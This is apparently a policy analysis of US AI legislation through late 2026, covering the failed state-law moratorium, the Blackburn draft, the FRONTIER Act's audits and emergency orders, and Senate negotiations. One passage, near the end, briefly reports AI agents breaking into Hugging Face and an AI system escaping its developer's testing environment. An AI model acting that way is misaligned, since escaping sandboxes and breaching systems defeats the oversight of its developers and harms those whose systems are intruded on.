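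The associations seem to object even when a state copies other states' rules. In its veto request, NetChoice cited Connecticut's threshold of 10^26 operations as part of the burden of complying with differing state laws, although California and New York use the same number. It also told Lamont that many state obligations "directly conflict" but gave no example. CTA asked Connecticut to wait and see how the California and New York laws performed, which is reasonable, but industry groups could repeat that request every year.

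States also copy the stricter parts of each other's laws. New York kept its 72-hour deadline when it adopted most of California's text, and Illinois then adopted the same deadline and penalties and added audits. If later states do the same, their laws will become both more alike and stricter. That would weaken the compliance-cost argument for federal rules but give companies a stronger reason to want a federal ceiling.

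## What lobbying changed in the federal drafts

A federal law barring states from setting stricter AI rules has to pass Congress, and its supporters have had to concede more with each attempt. In 2025 Republican leaders tried twice to block state AI laws without putting federal duties on developers in return, and failed both times. The leading House bill of July 2026 would displace much less state law. It would also require audits and incident reports, and give the federal government the power to halt dangerous models.

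### Two attempts with no duties attached

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later wrote that bill together, initially took opposite sides in the House debate over the ten-year moratorium. Obernolte argued that states grow attached to their own frameworks and then obstruct a national one. Trahan answered that consumers wanted Congress to rein in technology companies, "not to give them blanket immunity", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

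The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium by 215 to 214, but the vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium itself. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, wrote on X in June 2025 that she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed for the moratorium, the Financial Times reported. The attorneys general and state legislators who had written to Congress opposed it. Public Citizen's *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA* also credits social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals with opposing it. Conservative opponents mattered most because Republicans held 53 seats, so removing the provision required at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat voted to remove it.

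Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important of those Republicans. When she abandoned her compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, she said that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own, such as a law on children's online safety. Attorneys general had already published much the same objection. By the test applied to the state bills, the opponents probably influenced the outcome.

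The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates how many senators opposed it. Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

House Republican leaders tried again that November through the annual defense bill (NDAA), which Congress treats as must-pass. President Trump urged them to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was circulating language but had not published it, so opponents couldn't tell whether it offered any federal protection in exchange. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, still called the idea a "poison pill".

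At a hearing on AI chatbots, Trahan called the push "regressive, unconstitutional, and widely condemned", according to Common Dreams. On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described this as a defeat for a powerful coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI chief. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11.

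### Why duties became the price

The moratorium had been part of a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. The Center for American Progress pointed out that a revived moratorium would probably need 60 votes too. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, its supporters would have needed at least seven Democrats.

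The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, concluded that preemption would require a deal acceptable to both industry and its critics, and that the most likely outcome was no deal. In a June 2026 commentary for WLF, a free-market legal foundation, Jung also argued that preemption would need bipartisan compromise.

Some groups outside the Republican Party were open to a national AI law. Third Way's *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025) rejected the Republican proposals of that November but agreed with Trump that AI development needed a single federal standard. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wanted the standard to include a safety framework for the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive had suggested a similar compromise in June 2025.

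Anthropic's influence on the later drafts is unproven. Its proposal preceded those drafts and resembles them, but the sponsors' need for Democratic votes is a better explanation, and that need would have pushed them toward a trade regardless of what any company said.

### Blackburn's draft

After the moratorium failed, Sen. Blackburn wrote a draft that followed her principle of passing federal protections first. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* lists terms that few technology companies would like. AI developers would owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue over defective AI systems. People could also sue a company that trained a model on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.

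In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would also largely preempt state laws on digital replicas, meaning AI-generated copies of a person's voice or image. In 2025 Blackburn had tried to protect state laws on the use of a person's likeness from the moratorium. She was apparently willing to give up most of those laws if a federal rule replaced them.

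This looks like a bad bargain for a frontier developer. The three state frontier laws mostly require documents and reports, and overriding them would save much less than many lawsuits over training data could cost. A developer might reasonably prefer to keep the differing state laws.

Blackburn would also require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before deploying a system. The requirement closely resembles a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Developers would have to cooperate and provide information, but her office's summary includes no minimum safety score for models.

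### Three drafts compared

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 and their FRONTIER Act of July both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge developers' safety measures.

| | Blackburn draft | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main frontier duties | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
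| Outside checks | Energy Department evaluation; bias audits for high-risk systems | IVO checks both compliance and adequacy, twice a year | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest companies, also an IVO |
| Legal immunity for IVOs | Has no IVOs | Immune from claims over losses from models they audited | Broad, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |
| Incident reports | To the Department of Homeland Security | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
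| Whistleblowers | Anonymous reporting channel | Ban on retaliation; reinstatement and double back pay | No section of their own |
| Penalties | Damages, through lawsuits | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Power to stop a model | No deployment before the developer meets the evaluation program's requirements | None | Emergency orders |
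| State law displaced | Catastrophic-risk rules for frontier developers; most digital-replica laws | Rules on developing any AI model, for three years | Three frontier-safety subjects, with no end date |

The penalties in the two House texts are much higher than those in state laws. A large developer that published its safety framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under either text, because each day is penalized separately. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

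### What the sponsors dropped after June

Most subjects in the June draft were unrelated to frontier safety. The draft would have required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the share of lost jobs due to AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Other sections covered AI in schools, fraud penalties and data center cooling. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models.

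The FRONTIER Act kept only the parts within the Commerce Department's field. This probably had more to do with House procedure than with lobbying, since a bill that covers employment and education can need approval from several committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the smaller bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Four of its six sponsors, including Obernolte and Trahan, sit on Energy and Commerce.

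Procedure may also explain why the whistleblower section disappeared, because protection from retaliation is mainly employment law. The June version covered contractors as well as employees, and a worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back with double back pay. Companies had a reason to want the section removed, but none appears to have asked for that publicly, so their influence on the deletion is unproven.

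Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The House text does let anyone, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But a developer can violate the law without an incident, for example by ignoring its own safety framework, and the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for making any kind of report.

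The July bill narrowed the preemption clause that labor groups had opposed in the June draft, but it also removed the layoff disclosures, a loss for unions.

### New size tests and two kinds of audit

The June draft, like the state laws, used revenue alone to decide which developers were large. The July bill counts both revenue and AI spending over three years. A developer that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI in that period would escape the June draft's main duties but not the July bill's. The new test closes the gap that critics found in New York's revenue test.

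The July bill also opens a smaller gap for companies with high revenue but lower AI spending. A software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue might train one frontier model and spend only $400 million on AI over three years. The June draft would have treated it as large. The July bill would require it to report incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model, but would not require a safety framework or an audit.

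The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes two separate checks. Every large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year to determine whether it followed its own framework. The very largest must also retain an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough, and the IVO must report at least every six months. These requirements are lighter than the June draft's for companies just above the lower thresholds, but heavier for the very largest, which need both checks.

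The IVO requirement could take effect very late. The bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write licensing rules, and the requirement begins one year after the first IVO able to take on a client is licensed. If that happened nine months after enactment, the largest developers would have 21 months before they needed an IVO. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the requirement would never begin. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so an administration that disliked the program could quietly stall it.

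This makes Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint about the timing of preemption stronger than the group stated. The yearly compliance audits don't depend on licensing and would start after one year. But the judgment of whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, which no state law requires, might never be made.

### What an IVO would have to judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As an invented example, suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. At a 3 percent chance, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails.

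Many people would find a 1 percent chance of such a disaster unacceptable whatever the benefits, particularly since the company collects much of the gain while the public bears most of the risk. The developer would make this calculation first, and an IVO would review it only for the largest companies. Estimates of both numbers would be very rough.

### Emergency orders

The July bill's largest addition lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

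The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. If one followed the other, a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Willful violations would be a crime.

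The section also limits the government, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only under its terms. Developers would therefore deal with one department and one set of procedures. Trahan said this would benefit the public, arguing that responsibility for AI safety should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The section would also conflict with a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order model shutdowns.

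### Whose comments changed the bill?

Other House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, Tech Times reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that it traded away state protections "for nothing in return". The criticism was unfair to the provisions on frontier models, which went beyond state law on audits. It was more accurate for models below the frontier, where the draft would have displaced state rules on development and imposed few duties in their place.

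Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office credited seven weeks of feedback with narrowing the preemption clause and sharpening the rules on audits and reports. The table compares the main changes with requests on the public record.

| Change between June and July | Published request before the change | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption covers three subjects, not all AI development | State lawmakers and advocacy groups objected to the breadth of the ban | Documented |
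| Emergency orders added | A safety group called the draft too weak on advanced AI, without asking for this power | Unproven |
| Incident deadline cut from 15 days to 72 hours | None found | Unproven |
| AI spending added to the size test | None found | Unproven |
| IVO immunity narrowed | None found | Unproven |
| Whistleblower section dropped | None found | Unproven |
| Three-year limit on preemption dropped | None found | Unproven |

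The narrowing of preemption is the clearest case of outside influence on any of the federal texts. State lawmakers complained in writing on June 16 that the ban covered any AI model. The sponsors removed that language, and Trahan's office acknowledged the feedback. The office did not name a particular group, so the credit belongs to the opponents collectively.

Safety groups probably influenced the audit rules too. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute was worried by the June draft but praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" after what she described as substantial engagement. Nathan Calvin of Encode thanked the sponsors for taking feedback seriously. Neither named a clause their group had requested, so the groups' effect on specific clauses is unclear.

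State law is the most likely source of the new incident deadline. New York and Illinois both use 72 hours, and Illinois's governor had signed its law on July 6. The sponsors also adopted the ownership statements those states require and raised the penalty for operating without one from $1,000 to $10,000 a day. Zweifel-Keegan had already suspected that Illinois's bill affected the timing of the June draft.

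The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face came too late to have shaped much of the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment "just this week" when the sponsors introduced the bill on July 23. The text carries a date of July 22. (It also shows signs of hurry. The definitions have numbers, but other sections refer to them by letter.)

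Industry's influence is much harder to see. ITI had welcomed the June draft, but no association or frontier developer appears to have published a request that matches a July change. Some of the changes would suit companies. The bar on state law would never expire, the whistleblower remedies would be dropped, and only one federal official could halt a company's models. Congressional aides don't have to publish what lobbyists send them, so the lack of a public request is weak evidence that nobody made one.

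Trahan's office collected praise for the bill from groups across the political spectrum, including the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". The office quoted none of the main trade associations, including CCIA, whose absence Broadband Breakfast noted. They may have disliked the duties, or thought the narrower preemption clause offered too little in return for them.

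### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September 2026 Stan relayed a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

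The measures Senate negotiators were discussing would go further than the House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in two ways. A duty of care would apply to how a developer designs its product, whereas the House bill mostly requires the developer to have a plan, follow it and let outsiders check it. The measures also included a power to stop a release because a model was unsafe. Depending on the wording, that power could be much easier to use than the House bill's emergency power, which requires an imminent catastrophe.

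The main dispute was about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Many Republicans wanted industry to lead. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, told Roll Call that companies should first work out how to regulate themselves and that Congress could then write some of the results into law.

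Nobody had published the bill's text, so its terms can't be compared with what companies or safety groups requested. But Reuters's sources included a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least one outside interest was taking part in negotiations over a bill the public couldn't read. Reuters did not identify the lobbyist's client.

The talks seemed to be going slowly. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In mid-September Thune was unsure whether the bill would gain support, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote soon. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and opposed preempting states with a weak federal standard.

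President Trump was another obstacle. He wanted state laws gone but opposed new federal restrictions, and he called the warnings about AI a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Democrats would not vote for preemption unless it came with duties on AI companies, which the leaders who most wanted preemption opposed.

### Trahan's move to a floor

On November 19, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal rules. The change gave opponents of preemption most of what they had wanted since 2025. They may have influenced it, but this is unproven, and the election is a simpler explanation. Trahan's party was about to take control of the House, so she no longer needed to offer a Republican committee chair the ceiling on state protections that had lost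 her support among Democrats.

Trahan and Obernolte announced the July version of the bill together, but the November announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, called the revision "her updated" bill. It is unclear whether Obernolte supports a floor, and he may well not, since he defended the moratorium and promised a uniform standard in July.

The trade associations had apparently not responded in public by early December. Shortly before CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was due to join a December 1 panel on preemption, Broadband Breakfast treated whether the group would accept a floor as an open question. The associations may be waiting for the full text, since a floor that included IVOs would cost their members a very different amount from one set at California's level.

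### Where the proposals stand, and the next Congress

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Removed from the budget bill on July 1, 2025 |
| Defense-bill provision | Left out in December 2025 |
| Blackburn draft | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, whose frontier sections the FRONTIER Act replaced |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee when LegiScan recorded its status in September |
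| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | No public text known |
| Trahan's revision | Summary published; full text promised |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | An outline |

Beyer and Jacobs are Democrats and Maloy is a Republican, so their proposal is also bipartisan. It is still an outline, so it can't yet be compared clause by clause with the FRONTIER Act.

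Any bill still pending on January 3, 2027, lapses, and Democrats will then control both chambers, choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz. Hakeem Jeffries, as House minority leader, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI. A bill that blocks state laws and offers little in return now has almost no chance of passing for two years.

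Democrats can't pass their preferred bill alone either. They will be short of 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they need some Republicans and, in practice, Trump's signature. A strict federal floor would impose restrictions Trump opposes without creating the single standard he asked for. Smith and her coauthors nevertheless thought the midterms could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

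The most obvious trade is still a federal ceiling on state rules, combined with strong duties. Republicans and the companies would get a single rule, and Democrats would get audits and a power to stop dangerous releases that no state has enacted. The federal standard would have to be strong enough to satisfy Cantwell, and many state officials would still oppose the trade.

The companies also have more reason to make concessions than they did in 2025, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's yearly audits begin a year later, so developers that prefer a single federal audit have about 12 months to persuade Congress.
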